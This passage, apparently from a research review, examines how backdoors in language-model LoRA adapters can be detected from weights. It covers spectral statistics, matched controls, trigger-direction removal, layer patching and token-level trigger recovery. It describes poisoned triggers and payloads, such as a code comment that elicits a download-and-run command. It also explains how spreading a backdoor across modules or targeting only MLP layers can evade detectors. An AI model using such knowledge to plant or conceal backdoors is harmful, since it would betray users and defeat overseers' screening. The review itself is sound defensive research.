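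Tanveer's experiments with direct edits support the same conclusion, because some of the largest anomalies came from attacks that failed. Qwen2.5-3B and a small DeepSeek-R1 had z-scores of about 105 and 92, though their backdoors did not produce the payload. Phi-4-mini, whose backdoor worked, had a maximum z-score of 28.

### Matched controls and the dataset confound

A matched control for a backdoored adapter is a benign adapter trained on the same clean data, with the same seed and number of steps, so the two adapters' training differs only in the poisoned examples. If their weights differ consistently over many pairs, the poisoned examples must be the cause.

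Each condition removes a rival explanation. The subject of the training data affects the spectrum, as the image results show. The number of steps affects how far the weights move. The seed matters because it sets A's random starting values, A₀. Africa and colleagues show that if the full-matrix gradient is waᵀ, the first training step on B produces the update

−ηw(A₀ᵀA₀a)ᵀ

A₀ leaves the output direction w unchanged but distorts the input direction, so two adapters trained on identical data can start with different input directions if their seeds differ.

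None of the main comparisons of backdoored and benign adapters meets every condition, though one comes close.

| Study | Clean data in the two groups | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Lelle | The same 546 examples | Backdoored adapters see each clean example slightly less often |
| Sun and colleagues | Random subsets of the same dataset | The subsets, and the payload text |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Eight datasets for the benign group, none named for the backdoored group | Possibly the subject matter |
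| Africa and colleagues | Portraits grouped by age in both | Extra ordinary images in the backdoored group |
| Tanveer | Not described for the benign adapter | Twice as many examples in the backdoored adapter |

Lelle has the best design because the two groups' training sets differ only in the poisoned examples. But training always stops after 200 steps of 16 examples, so the backdoored adapters, with 15 to 24 extra examples in their training set, are trained on each clean example about 3 to 4 per cent less often. This difference is small, but so are the rises in norm that Lelle measured, which are only 1 to 3 per cent for most projections. Adding the same number of extra clean examples to the benign training set would remove this difference.

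The fixed-layer benchmark is the most exposed to a dataset confound, because the clean data used to train its backdoored adapters could be anything. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues call their benchmark matched, but they mean that all three model families have the same numbers and types of adapter. Their classifier could be detecting the training dataset instead of a backdoor, just as 128 singular values were enough to identify the subject of an image adapter.

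In image research, Duszenko and Bielak trained a detector for harmful content on 160 adapters and reached 98 per cent accuracy. But the harmful half had been trained on sexually explicit anime drawings and the other half on photographs, so the detector may have learned to distinguish drawings from photographs.

Africa and colleagues checked whether the source of the photographs explained their result by training a detector on birds from one collection and testing it on birds from another. The AUROC was 0.77 in one direction and 0.85 in the other, compared with 0.957 when they pooled both collections. They conclude that u₁ encodes the subject of the photographs and not merely their source. The drop suggests that the source also has some influence, although part of the drop could be because one collection contained only woodpeckers.

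Even a perfectly matched control would show only that the poisoned examples changed the weights, and a harmless conditional rule might change them in the same way. A stronger test would add a third group of adapters, trained on the same clean data plus a benign rule such as "answer in French when the question is about cooking". If a detector flagged them as often as the backdoored adapters, it would be detecting conditional behaviour in general. None of the studies in the table trained such a group.

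### Ranking adapters for closer inspection

Defenders of weight-based screening can concede most of this and still find the statistics useful, because a statistic can reduce the number of adapters to test by slower methods even if it doesn't prove malice.

How much spectral screening helps depends on how many benign adapters have spectra as concentrated as those of the backdoored ones. Suppose a repository has 10,000 adapters, 100 of them backdoored, and every backdoored adapter has a concentrated spectrum. If 10 per cent of the benign adapters do too, the screener has 1,090 left to examine. With 1,260 generations per adapter, the size of Lelle's prefix test, the work falls from 12.6 million generations to about 1.4 million, and the backdoored share rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. If 60 per cent of the benign adapters have concentrated spectra, 6,040 remain and the backdoored share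 is under 2 per cent. A repository full of single-subject image adapters would probably be nearer the second case.

Ranking adapters by how unusual they look can also favour the wrong ones. Africa and colleagues tested detectors trained without labels, which flagged adapters unlike the others. These recognised adapters for textures and scenes with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.92, but scored 0.49 on the age adapters, which stood in for harmful content. A classifier trained on labelled age adapters did much better, and made no confident misclassifications on 627 adapters for unrelated subjects. Labelling those adapters required knowing what to look for, and someone screening for backdoors usually does not know the payload.

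Tanveer's scanner flags weight anomalies for investigation but gives its strongest verdict only to models that produce suspicious output, such as a request to run a program. In a test on 22 models, it gave that verdict to four of the five backdoored models and none of the 17 clean ones. But it also marked all 17 clean models as suspicious, so a user would still have had to investigate every one. The scanner had no trusted copies for comparison in that test, so the warnings came from other evidence, such as unusual activations, and don't show how well a weight-based ranking would work.

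The monitor in *Watch the Weights* tracks every direction and flags any input that activates one to an unusual degree, so no one has to decide in advance which directions are malicious. This requires running the model, and it can catch a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger.

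## Whether a trigger carried by one direction makes the spectrum look concentrated

A backdoor can work through a single direction of an update even if that direction isn't the strongest. Energy concentration depends on how strong the backdoor's direction is compared with everything else the adapter learned, which the rank-one derivation doesn't determine.

Both sides of the dispute tend to merge the idea that one direction carries the trigger with the idea that one direction dominates the spectrum. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reason that if a backdoor uses a narrow low-rank channel, the geometry of the update should differ from that of a benign one. Lelle treats both ideas as a single hypothesis and rejects it because concentration statistics scored near chance. Those scores are evidence only against dominance, so a backdoor could still run through one direction in each module without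 changing them.

### Adding a backdoor to a task spectrum

Suppose the task gives an update the singular values 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the adapter allows a rank of at least 5. The attacker adds a backdoor s·uvᵀ of strength s, whose output direction u and input direction v are perpendicular to all the task's directions. The sum is already a singular value decomposition, so its singular values are 5, 4, 3, 2 and s.

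| Backdoor strength | Spectrum | Energy concentration | Entropy (nats) | Stable rank | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 4, 3, 2) | 0.357 | 1.33 | 2.16 | 7.35 |
| 1 | (5, 4, 3, 2, 1) | 0.333 | 1.49 | 2.20 | 7.42 |
| 5 | (5, 5, 4, 3, 2) | 0.263 | 1.56 | 3.16 | 8.89 |
| 8 | (8, 5, 4, 3, 2) | 0.364 | 1.50 | 1.84 | 10.86 |
| 16 | (16, 5, 4, 3, 2) | 0.533 | 1.31 | 1.21 | 17.61 |

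A weak backdoor makes the spectrum look flatter. At strength 1, concentration falls and the norm rises by less than 1 per cent. Concentration is lowest when the backdoor is as strong as the task's strongest direction. At strength 8, concentration has only just returned to roughly the clean update's level. The backdoored update is then more concentrated than the clean one by stable rank but less concentrated by entropy.

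The crossing points are easy to find. Once s is larger than σ₁, the task's largest singular value, the new concentration is s/(S + s), where S is the sum of the task's singular values. This exceeds the clean concentration c = σ₁/S only if

s > σ₁ / (1 − c)

which is 7.8 here. Stable rank falls below its clean value R when s > σ₁/√(1 − 1/R), or 6.8. Entropy does not fall below its clean value until s reaches about 15, three times the task's strongest direction, because it treats any extra direction as a further spreading of the total.

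The backdoor itself may need only a small singular value. In the earlier worked example, a singular value of 1 multiplied the odds in favour of the payload by about 22,000, because the trigger had a large component along the input direction. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that triggers stand out in this way. It examined the vector Ax, the r numbers that A produces from a module's input, in 75 backdoored adapters. Its score for a prompt is high when this vector is large at a few tokens and small elsewhere. Prompts with the trigger scored higher than clean ones in every adapter, with a median ratio of 1.78. The score measures activations, so it is an inference that a small singular value would be enough.

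### When the spectrum does concentrate

A backdoor raises concentration more easily if the adapter learned little from its ordinary task, because the strength the backdoor must exceed is a multiple of σ₁. If the task spectrum were (1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4), a backdoor of strength 1.6 would be enough to raise concentration, and one of strength 2 would raise it from 0.357 to 0.417.

The number of adapted modules matters because a backdoor's strength can be divided among them. Suppose that a backdoor needs a total strength of 40, and that all modules are equally effective and have the task spectrum (5, 4, 3, 2), which has a concentration of 0.357. If the backdoor is spread over four modules, it adds a direction of strength 10 to each, and their concentration rises to 0.417. If it is spread over 196 modules, it adds a direction of strength about 0.2 to each, and their concentration falls slightly to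 0.352.

An adapter whose rank is nearly full has no room for a new direction. If the adapter in the table had rank 4 and a backdoor of strength 8 displaced the weakest task direction, the spectrum would be (8, 5, 4, 3). Concentration would be 0.40 and entropy 1.32, and both would now indicate a more concentrated update.

The backdoor may also reuse a direction that the task already has. If it writes along the task's strongest output direction but responds to a new input direction, the two merge into a single component with singular value √(25 + s²). The update gains no extra singular value, so concentration rises at any strength, though at s = 1 only from 0.357 to 0.362. If the backdoor shares the input direction as well, the strengths add, and s = 1 raises concentration to 0.40.

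### Removing one direction from each module

*Suppression Is Not Erasure* reports the most direct experiment on these questions. Fu and Gao trained rank-8 adapters on 1,000 technical instructions and 50 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples trained the model to respond to a code comment at the end of the prompt with a command that downloads and runs a script. The main adapter modifies 168 modules of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B.

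To find the trigger's direction in a module, they ran 12 ordinary instructions with and without each of six suffixes and recorded how each suffix changed the adapter's contribution to the output. They took the top singular direction of the 72 differences and projected it out of B, so that the adapter could no longer change the output in that direction. They then tested 240 prompts, pairing each of 12 instructions with 20 suffixes, one of which was the real trigger. The attack's success rate fell from 60.4 per cent to zero on these prompts, and from 70.3 per cent to zero on 1,000 prompts with new instructions. Removing random directions instead didn't help.

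"One direction" here means a different direction for each module. Removing a single direction shared by all modules of the same output size left 24.2 per cent of attacks working. Removing the per-module directions left about a third of the trigger's squared effect on the adapter's outputs, so the result does not show that those directions contain the whole backdoor. The remaining effect was evidently too small to produce the payload. An attack fails once the payload's lead becomes negative, even if the adapter still pushes the output towards it.

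The update was only moderately concentrated. The top direction of ΔW accounted for 44.6 per cent of the sum of squared singular values on average, ranging from 21 to 92 per cent across modules. An even rank-8 spectrum would give 12.5 per cent, and the invented task spectrum (5, 4, 3, 2) gives 46 per cent without any backdoor. Fu and Gao also report a median ratio of 0.67 between the second and first singular values, but this is for the factor B alone, so it depends partly on how training divided the update between B and A.

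Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) reach a similar conclusion about activations in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*. At each layer, they subtract the model's average activation on ordinary replies from its average on triggered ones, and find that the resulting direction captures most of the backdoor's behaviour. It also overlaps with the directions that make a model refuse harmful requests. Their method needs a known trigger and edits 46 matrices, the attention and MLP output projections of layers 12 to 34. Each matrix can contribute a small part of the same activation shift, so a single activation direction doesn't imply that any one weight update has a dominant direction.

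### Harmless suffixes and the same top direction

Fu and Gao's method also worked when they replaced the suspicious suffixes with polite ones, such as "thank you" and "please". In an adapter with three triggers, removing the direction found with the polite suffixes cut the attack's success rate on those triggers from 94.4 per cent to zero.

B amplifies its input most along its own strongest direction. If a suffix changes the r numbers entering B by equal amounts along B's first and second input directions, the change starts at 45 degrees from the first. When the second singular value is 0.67 times the first, the change leaves B at 34 degrees from the top output direction. Polite suffixes produced a direction with a median cosine of 0.92 to B's top direction, and the set that included the real trigger produced one with a cosine of 0.88. The method therefore did not single out a direction specific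 to the trigger. Fu and Gao prove an inequality for this effect and confirm it on all 11,880 module and prompt pairs. Because a proved inequality must hold on every pair, the evidence comes from the cosines rather than from that check.

The same projection does comparable damage to a benign adapter. It removed 41 per cent of B's squared norm in an adapter that Fu and Gao had trained to give short replies, compared with 39 per cent for the three-trigger adapter under the same polite suffixes. The benign adapter's average reply grew from 56 to 119 characters, most of the way back to the base model's 141. In this pair, the benign adapter's leading direction was at least as prominent as the backdoored one's, and it carried the adapter's ordinary task.

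The trigger and the task also overlap. In the backdoored adapter, the squared cosine between the main direction of the trigger's effect and that of the adapter's ordinary output averaged 0.55 across modules, compared with about 0.125 for unrelated directions in eight dimensions. This backdoor is therefore closer to the merged case above than to the perpendicular one in the table.

### Similar spectra with different backdoors

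Fu and Gao repeated the polite-suffix removal on adapters with other kinds of trigger. The ratio in the table is again the median for B.

| Trigger | Second to first singular value | Attack success before | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code comment at the end | 0.67 | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary business phrases | 0.65 | 100% | 0% |
| Clause at the start or in mid-sentence | 0.71 | 83.3% | 8.3% |
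| Double-negation sentence style | 0.70 | 100% | 54.2% |
| Two clauses together | 0.67 | 100% | 0% |
| Two clauses together, stricter training | 0.63 | 25% | 0% |

More than half of the sentence-style backdoor's attacks survived the removal of one direction, so the backdoor did not depend on a single direction. Removing six directions from both B and A stopped the attacks. But its ratio, 0.70, is close to the 0.67 of the code-comment backdoor, which removing one direction stopped. The two adapters with surviving attacks have the highest ratios, so there may be a weak relation, but six adapters are too few to establish it. Even if the relation exists, a difference of 0.03 in a median would be of little use to a screener.

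The base model Spark-X2.6-4B also breaks the pattern. Removing a direction from each module left the exact trigger working every time. Fu and Gao then shrank B as a whole. The trigger worked 91.7 per cent of the time with B at 70 per cent of its original size, 25 per cent of the time at half size, and never at 30 per cent. They conclude that the backdoor is spread redundantly over all eight directions. The failed removal supports this better than the shrinking does, because shrinking an adapter enough disables any backdoor in it.

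### Rotating an adapter without changing its spectrum

A further control by Fu and Gao concerns every statistic of singular values. They multiplied B in each module of a benign adapter by a random rotation matrix Q. Since QᵀQ = I,

(QΔW)ᵀ(QΔW) = ΔWᵀΔW

and the rotated update has exactly the same singular values and input directions as the original. Only the output directions change. In practice, all 1,344 singular values stayed the same to within two millionths.

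Rotation erased the effect of the benign training, which had made the original adapter resist later poisoning. After two epochs of training on five poisoned examples, the attack worked 41.7 per cent of the time on the original adapter and 100 per cent of the time on both the rotated adapter and the plain base model. The rotated adapter's loss in the first epoch was 2.31, close to the base model's 2.27 and well below the original adapter's 3.02.

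A spectrum alone therefore can't identify what an adapter learned. A detector that uses only the singular values of whole updates must give the original and rotated adapters the same score. It can still work if training a backdoor tends to produce different singular values from training a benign task, but that tendency is a statistical regularity of a particular collection of adapters.

### Why the published results disagree

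These considerations may explain why concentration separated adapters in the fixed-layer benchmark but did little to separate them in Lelle's collection. The arithmetic is certain, and Fu and Gao's experiments support the overlap between trigger and task, at least in their own adapters. Applying the explanation to the other two collections is an inference, because neither study measured how strong the backdoor's direction was compared with the task's.

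Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained only four updates, all in one layer, so each had to carry a large share of the backdoor. The clean tasks also give the model no reason to output their example payload, "HACKED", so the backdoor probably needed its own output direction. Under those conditions a strong backdoor raises concentration, while a weak one lowers it. This would explain a reversal between model families, which the rank-one argument alone could not. It would also fit the finding that the payload seldom appeared in the top direction at 1 per cent poisoning but usually did at 5 per cent. Another possible explanation is that the backdoored adapters had different clean training data, which could change concentration even without the trigger.

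Lelle's adapters had 196 updates across which the backdoor could be spread. Their MLP gate projections grew by 2.9 per cent in norm, which would correspond to a separate backdoor direction of strength 1.8 in the example. That direction would lower concentration from 0.357 to 0.317 and raise entropy from 1.33 to 1.54. But entropy was lower in the backdoored adapters, so the backdoor can't simply have been a new perpendicular direction.

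The merged case fits better. Lelle's payload, the label BENIGN, is one of the two answers the task already teaches, so the backdoor could reuse the task's output direction. At the same strength, it would then change concentration only from 0.357 to 0.371 and entropy from 1.334 to 1.327. Differences between seeds could hide shifts this small in many statistics, but entropy depends on all the singular values and might still show one after averaging over the MLP modules. That last step is a guess that could be checked by measuring the overlap in Lelle's adapters, as Fu and Gao did in theirs.

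Variety among benign adapters made norms less useful in the fixed-layer benchmark than in Lelle's collection, but it does less harm to concentration. Concentration doesn't change when the whole update grows or shrinks, so differences in update size between datasets don't affect it. The largest singular value scales with the update, and in that benchmark it reached AUROCs of only 0.62 to 0.65, below those for concentration.

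None of these studies trained adapters on the same poisoned data with four modules and with 196, which would isolate the effect of the number of modules. Obidov and colleagues rejected 98.5 per cent of triggered prompts when they monitored the 5 per cent of modules that were steadiest on clean prompts, compared with 81.2 per cent when they monitored every module. This suggests that the choice of modules matters. Averaging a spectral statistic over a whole adapter could dilute a local signal in the same way, though they did not test spectra.

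Averaging can also hide a signal within one update. Pitzalis and colleagues argue that statistics of whole updates miss signatures in individual attention heads, and the example shows how this could happen. Suppose the task's output directions are spread evenly over 32 heads and stay perpendicular within each head. The task's singular values in one head are then 5, 4, 3 and 2 divided by √32. If a backdoor of strength 2 writes only to that head, concentration falls from 0.357 to 0.313 over the whole update but rises to 0.447 in that head. This may partly explain why Z-PEFT worked on PADBench when the five-statistic form of the fixed-layer detector did not. However, real backdoors are unlikely to be confined to one head like this, and Z-PEFT's classifier did not rely on any single head.

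## Which layers and modules carry the mark

A backdoor may leave a strong mark in some of an adapter's weight updates and none in others, so a detector that checks only part of the adapter can miss it. Studies have found evidence that the mark is concentrated in late attention layers, in the MLP projections in the second half of the network, or in the first few layers, while one analysis found no favoured place. Most of the disagreement comes from which weights each study trained and how it measured them.

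### The layer sweep behind the fixed-layer detector

The fixed-layer detector uses layer 21 because of a sweep in which Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fine-tuned adapters at different layers and scored how well the backdoored adapters separated from the benign ones. At rank 16, the score was 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27.

Each score is the average of four measures: the AUROC and accuracy of a simple classifier, the symmetric KL divergence (which measures how far apart two distributions are), and a spectral measure of the update that the paper doesn't define. Before averaging, the researchers rescaled each measure so that its lowest value in the sweep became 0 and its highest became 1. Layer 9's score of 0.07 therefore puts it near the bottom of the sweep, but doesn't mean that detection there was close to chance. Even if the AUROCs had ranged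 only from 0.85 to 0.95, the layer with the lowest AUROC would have scored 0 on that measure.

The sweep's scores show at which layer a backdoor confined to one layer is easiest to recognise. They don't show where a backdoor would end up if training could change the whole network, because each adapter in the sweep has updates at only one layer. The scores also may not apply equally to all three base models, since layer 21 is three quarters of the way through Llama-3.2-3B but little more than halfway through Qwen2.5-3B, and Gemma-2-2B has no layer 27.

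Within layer 21, the most useful attention projection depends on the base model. The researchers compared projections by averaging the absolute values of each one's five weights in the detector's regression. In Qwen, the value projection had the largest average, 0.508. In Llama, the query, output and key projections all had large averages, and in Gemma the query and value projections had the largest. These averages are only a rough guide, because the detector makes no errors in any of the three families and many other sets of weights could probably do as well. Still, they don't support relying on the same single projection in every model.

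### Replacing module outputs in Lelle's adapters

Lelle used activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal activations with ones saved from a different run, to test which projections a backdoor needs to work. Lelle first ran a clean adapter on 30 injection prompts that carried the trigger and saved the outputs of one kind of projection. Lelle then ran a backdoored adapter on the same prompts and substituted the saved outputs in four consecutive layers at a time, which gives 25 windows across the 28 layers. Without patching, the backdoored adapter let through 22 of the 30 prompts, a success rate of 0.733.

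| Patched projection | Lowest attack success | Layers where it occurred | Average over all windows | Windows below 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value (attention) | 0.467 | 20–23 | 0.605 | 0 of 25 |
| Gate (MLP) | 0.100 | 17–20 | 0.371 | 6 of 25 |
| Down (MLP) | 0.033 | 18–21 | 0.276 | 13 of 25 |

Patching the down projection in layers 18 to 21 let only one prompt through. Lelle concludes that the response to the trigger runs through the MLP blocks from about layer 14 to layer 25, and that the down projection is the strongest single cause.

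The ranking of the two MLP projections is less informative than it looks, because of how an MLP block in Qwen works:

output = W_down(φ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Here φ is a fixed nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The down projection comes last, so replacing its output replaces the output of the whole block, including everything the gate and up updates contributed. Replacing the gate's output leaves the backdoored up and down projections in place. Patching the down projection could therefore have a larger effect than patching the gate, even if the down update itself did nothing.

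The attention control has the opposite weakness, because the value projection is an intermediate step and patching it leaves the query, key and output updates active. Lelle calls the value pathway causally uninvolved, but patching it in the most effective window reduced the number of successful attacks from 22 to 14, and the average over all windows was also below the unpatched rate. Patching the attention output projection would allow a fair comparison with the MLP blocks. The experiment is good evidence that the trigger's effect passes through MLP blocks in the second half of the network, but weak evidence that attention isn't involved. It also used only one clean and one backdoored adapter.

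A different projection grows most in norm. At 1.5B it was the gate projection, which an earlier version of Lelle's paper proposed as the backdoor's pathway, but Lelle withdrew that idea after the patching experiment. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the up projection grew most, by 3.63 per cent in adapters with at least 25 poisoned examples, compared with 1.68 per cent for the gate and 0.40 per cent for the down projection. On Llama 3.2 1B, the gate again grew most, by 4.11 per cent, and the down projection shrank by 1.23 per cent.

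The 7B figures come from three backdoored adapters that share one seed, while the clean average covers four seeds, so some of the growth may come from the seed. When Lelle included adapters with 15 and 20 poisoned examples, the up projection still grew the most, but the attention output projection grew by 1.06 per cent, more than the gate or the down projection. Lelle expects the down projection to matter most at 7B too, but has not yet run the patching experiment at that size.

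### Naming the trigger from early layers

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found a mark near the start of the network in small language models that were fully fine-tuned, not trained with low-rank adapters. The models were trained to answer questions about capital cities correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer, but a prefix such as "Quartz ledger:" makes the backdoored models agree with the user. Some training examples paired honest answers with decoy prefixes that shared a word with the trigger, so a method that only detected unusual prefixes would often pick a decoy. Khilar also froze the token embeddings, the table that turns each token into a vector, so the trigger could leave no trace there.

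The method measures how strongly the weight change ΔW acts on each token in the vocabulary. ΔW is the difference between a matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted clean fine-tune.

1. Run the base model on each token k after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and average the vectors that enter a given layer l. Call the result x_l[k].
2. Compute the length of ΔW x_l[k] for each matrix that reads the layer's input, and average the lengths. Do this separately for attention (query, key and value) and for the MLP (gate and up), in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8.
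3. Compute the same score for pairs of clean fine-tunes. Subtract the token's average score in those pairs and divide by its standard deviation there.
4. Take each token's highest standardised score at any layer, and report the top token that consists of letters and has at least three of them.

For a rank-one update σuvᵀ, the length in step 2 is σ|vᵀx|, the singular value times the size of the token's component along the input direction v. A spectral statistic depends on σ but not v, so it can't show which token an update responds to.

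Step 3 matters because fine-tunes of the same base model tend to amplify the same tokens whatever they learn. Raw scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Suppose a common word scores 9 in the suspect model and averages 8.5 in clean pairs, with a standard deviation of 1. Its standardised score is only 0.5. A trigger token that scores 5, against a clean average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, has a standardised score of 6, so it ranks far above the common word.

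Khilar finalized the procedure before testing it on 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. In every model, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it was "ledger", ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. The models cover six trigger phrases but share one task and one payload, and none has more than half a billion parameters.

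Khilar scored three earlier backdoors both ways, and the method found the trigger in all three with standardisation and in none without it. But an early version with raw scores found the trigger in 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models and in all three models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, so Khilar's statement that the method recovers nothing without standardisation is too strong. That version failed on all three models based on the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B, and on all six based on GPT-2 or Pythia, another family of small language models. An auditor would not know in advance which base models raw scores work for.

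### Early reading and late writing

Research on triggers that make a whole model switch language suggests why both the early and final layers could carry a mark. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports that the internal representation of the trigger forms between 7.5 and 25 per cent of the way through the network, in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), attention heads in the first 10 to 20 per cent of layers gather the trigger's tokens into the last position of the prompt. The signal then crosses the middle layers in directions that probes for the output language do not detect, so they still classify the text as English. According to *LLM Forensics* (2026), the MLP in the final layer converts the signal into higher scores for French words.

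These are whole models and not adapters, and changing the language is an unusually broad payload. But any backdoor has to recognise its trigger before it can write its payload, so training that can reach every layer may leave traces of the trigger early and of the payload late. The studies of where the mark lies each had access to different parts of that pathway:

| Study | Weights that training could change | Where the researchers looked | Main finding |
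|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Attention projections in one layer | The same layer | Clearest at layers 21 and 27 |
| Lelle | Attention and MLP projections in every layer | Outputs of three projections in every layer | MLP blocks, about layers 14 to 25 |
| Khilar | Everything except the token embeddings | Matrices that read the layer's input, layers 0 to 8 | Trigger token visible in early layers |
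| Pitzalis and colleagues | Mostly query and value projections in every layer | Query and value updates in every layer | No dominant layer, head or projection |

An adapter confined to layer 21 can respond to a trigger because the unchanged layers before it have already processed the trigger's tokens. Its updates must both recognise the trigger and produce the payload, with only a few layers left before the output. This fits the earlier finding that the strongest direction at this layer often points towards the payload's tokens. An adapter confined to layer 3 or 9 must produce the payload through many unchanged layers, so its output directions need not resemble the payload.

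The low scores at layers 3 and 9 could also mean that the backdoors there were weaker. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues don't report attack success by layer. Khilar cites an older study, BadEdit, which installed backdoors in GPT2-XL by editing its weights directly. BadEdit found the backdoors weakest when it edited only the first ten or the last five layers. Khilar acknowledges that such results are evidence against reading early layers, but attributes the difference to the type of training, since a full fine-tune can change every layer.

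The result for Z-PEFT is compatible with all this, since its highest-ranked feature groups came mostly from late layers, though none dominated. Pitzalis and colleagues report that the most important fifth of the groups supplied about 95 per cent of the total attribution, but that fifth contains nearly 10,000 groups. The spread also partly reflects the classifier, whose penalty on large weights encourages it to divide weight among correlated features. If a backdoor leaves similar marks in many layers, no single layer will dominate, so an even attribution doesn't rule out a strong local mark.

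### A trace of the trigger and the weights that run it

A weight change can reveal a backdoor even if the backdoor doesn't depend on it. The scan found the trigger, but when Khilar restored every weight the scan reads to its original value, the backdoor still succeeded on 97 per cent of triggered prompts.

Khilar also reset whole layers and found that no window of four layers was necessary for the backdoor, so other weights could still produce it. Resetting layers one after another from the start of the network stopped the backdoor only after 7, 9 and 15 layers in the three models tested. The method scans only the matrices that read a layer's input, and only in even-numbered layers, so the restored models probably still had a working copy of the backdoor in the matrices it did not scan.

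Gradient descent explains how a trace can appear in weights that the backdoor doesn't need. As in the earlier derivation for narrow training, the weight change is a sum of terms −ηgₜxₜᵀ, one for each training step. It therefore acts on token k as

ΔW x[k] = −η Σ gₜ (xₜᵀx[k])

The result is large if many training inputs resembled token k and their gradients pointed in similar directions. Every matrix that the trigger passes through receives such a contribution, whether or not the backdoor ends up relying on that matrix. The decoys leave less of a trace, probably because the model can answer those prompts the same way it answers plain ones, so their gradients soon shrink. This account is a simplification, since Khilar used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales the gradients.

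The trace can outlast the backdoor. In one Qwen model, further training of the early layers on clean data destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked a token from the trigger first.

Lelle's patching experiment nearly stopped the attack by replacing outputs in just four layers. This need not conflict with Khilar's reset results, because the two interventions do different things. Suppose layers 2 and 4 have learned to recognise the trigger, and the MLP in layer 19 turns their signal into the payload. Resetting the weights of either early layer leaves the other working. Resetting layer 19 may do little if the base model's MLP can pass the signal on. Patching the output of layer 19 with values from a clean run removes the signal whichever layer it came from. Patching shows where the trigger's effect passes through the network, and resetting shows which learned changes the attack needs,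 but neither shows where a spectral or norm statistic will be largest.

A screener can use a trace in the weights even if that trace doesn't cause the backdoor's behaviour. In a separate test on six backdoors, the attack's average success rate fell from 100 to 5 per cent when the token that the method had identified was deleted from the prompt. But restoring the marked weights would not have repaired the model. Such a trace is also a less reliable guide to new adapters, because a different way of training might install the same backdoor without leaving it.

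### Detectors that read only attention

Layer 21 lies within the range that Lelle's patching identified, so the fixed-layer detector may be using roughly the right depth. But it uses only that layer's attention updates, and PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT usually use only the query and value updates. None of these detectors covers the MLP projections, where patching had its largest effects.

Attention updates do carry some of the signal. In Lelle's 1.5B collection, their average norm alone separated the two groups fairly well, though not as well as that of the MLP updates. Whether that is enough could depend on the base model. While developing the token method, Khilar ran an earlier version on the attention and MLP matrices separately, with three backdoored models for each of three base models:

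| Base model | Trigger found from attention | Trigger found from MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

An attention-only version would have missed the trigger in six of the nine models, so the final method scans both kinds of matrix. The samples are small and these are full fine-tunes, but for two of the three base models, the attention-only version would have missed the trigger in every fine-tune.

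The gap is widest for an adapter that modifies only MLP projections. Its attention updates are zero, so the fixed-layer detector's norms and energy concentration are zero, and the kurtosis of the entries is undefined. The calibration set contains no such values, so a "benign" verdict would be uninformative. A screener should check which modules an adapter modifies before trusting the score.

The existing benchmarks can't measure how much an attention-only detector loses, because neither PADBench nor the fixed-layer collection contains adapters with MLP updates. That would require training attention-only and MLP-only adapters and checking whether they carry the same signature, which Lelle lists as future work.

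## Whether the signature survives a change of rank, learning rate or adapter method

Whoever trains an adapter chooses its rank, learning rate, number of training steps, method and target modules. These choices change the size and spectrum of the weight updates, as a backdoor can, so a detector calibrated on adapters trained with one set of choices may misclassify adapters trained with another.

Some of these failures can be fixed with a new threshold. If all the scores have shifted but backdoored adapters still score higher than benign ones from the same recipe, a few benign adapters from the new recipe are enough to set it. If the two groups no longer score differently, no threshold will help. AUROC within one recipe measures only the ordering of scores, so it can be 1 even when the old threshold flags every benign adapter.

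### Why the recipe changes the size of an update

The first training step shows how rank and learning rate affect the norm. B starts at zero, and optimisers of the Adam family, which Lelle used, initially move every entry of B by roughly the learning rate η, however large the gradient is. Each of B's r columns then has a length of about η√d. If the random rows of A are nearly perpendicular and each has length ℓ, the product has norm

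‖BA‖_F ≈ ηℓ√(dr)

Doubling the learning rate doubles the norm of BA, and doubling the rank multiplies it by about 1.41. The full update ΔW also includes the factor α/r, which halves when r doubles and α stays fixed, so the norm of ΔW falls with rank even though the norm of BA rises. These relations hold less closely over many steps, because A changes too.

Khilar's experiments on GPT-2-medium show how much the learning rate can matter over a whole run, although they used full fine-tunes, not low-rank adapters. In one experiment, Khilar trained the first six layers separately on clean data and divided the norm of their weight change by the median for ordinary clean fine-tunes. The ratio was 0.49 after one epoch and 0.86 after eight. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter reduced the eight-epoch ratio by about 70 per cent, to 0.25.

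In Lelle's main collection, poisoning raised the standard deviation of the norms by only 4.4 per cent. If differences in training recipe made this statistic vary across a repository with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, the backdoor's effect size would be 0.44 and the AUROC about 0.62, even if nothing else varied.

### Rank and the threshold problem

Lelle trained twelve more adapters of the 1.5B Qwen model, six at rank 8 and six at rank 32. At each rank, three adapters were benign and three were backdoored with 25 poisoned examples, and both groups used the same three seeds. The table shows the standard deviation of the norms, with the original rank-16 collection for comparison.

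| Rank | Benign (× 10⁻⁴) | Backdoored (× 10⁻⁴) | Flagged by the rank-16 threshold of 1.052 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.775–0.813 | 0.829–0.855 | No adapters |
| 16 | 1.024–1.052 | 1.062–1.119 | All 30 backdoored, no benign |
| 32 | 1.255–1.281 | 1.304–1.343 | All 3 backdoored, all 3 benign |

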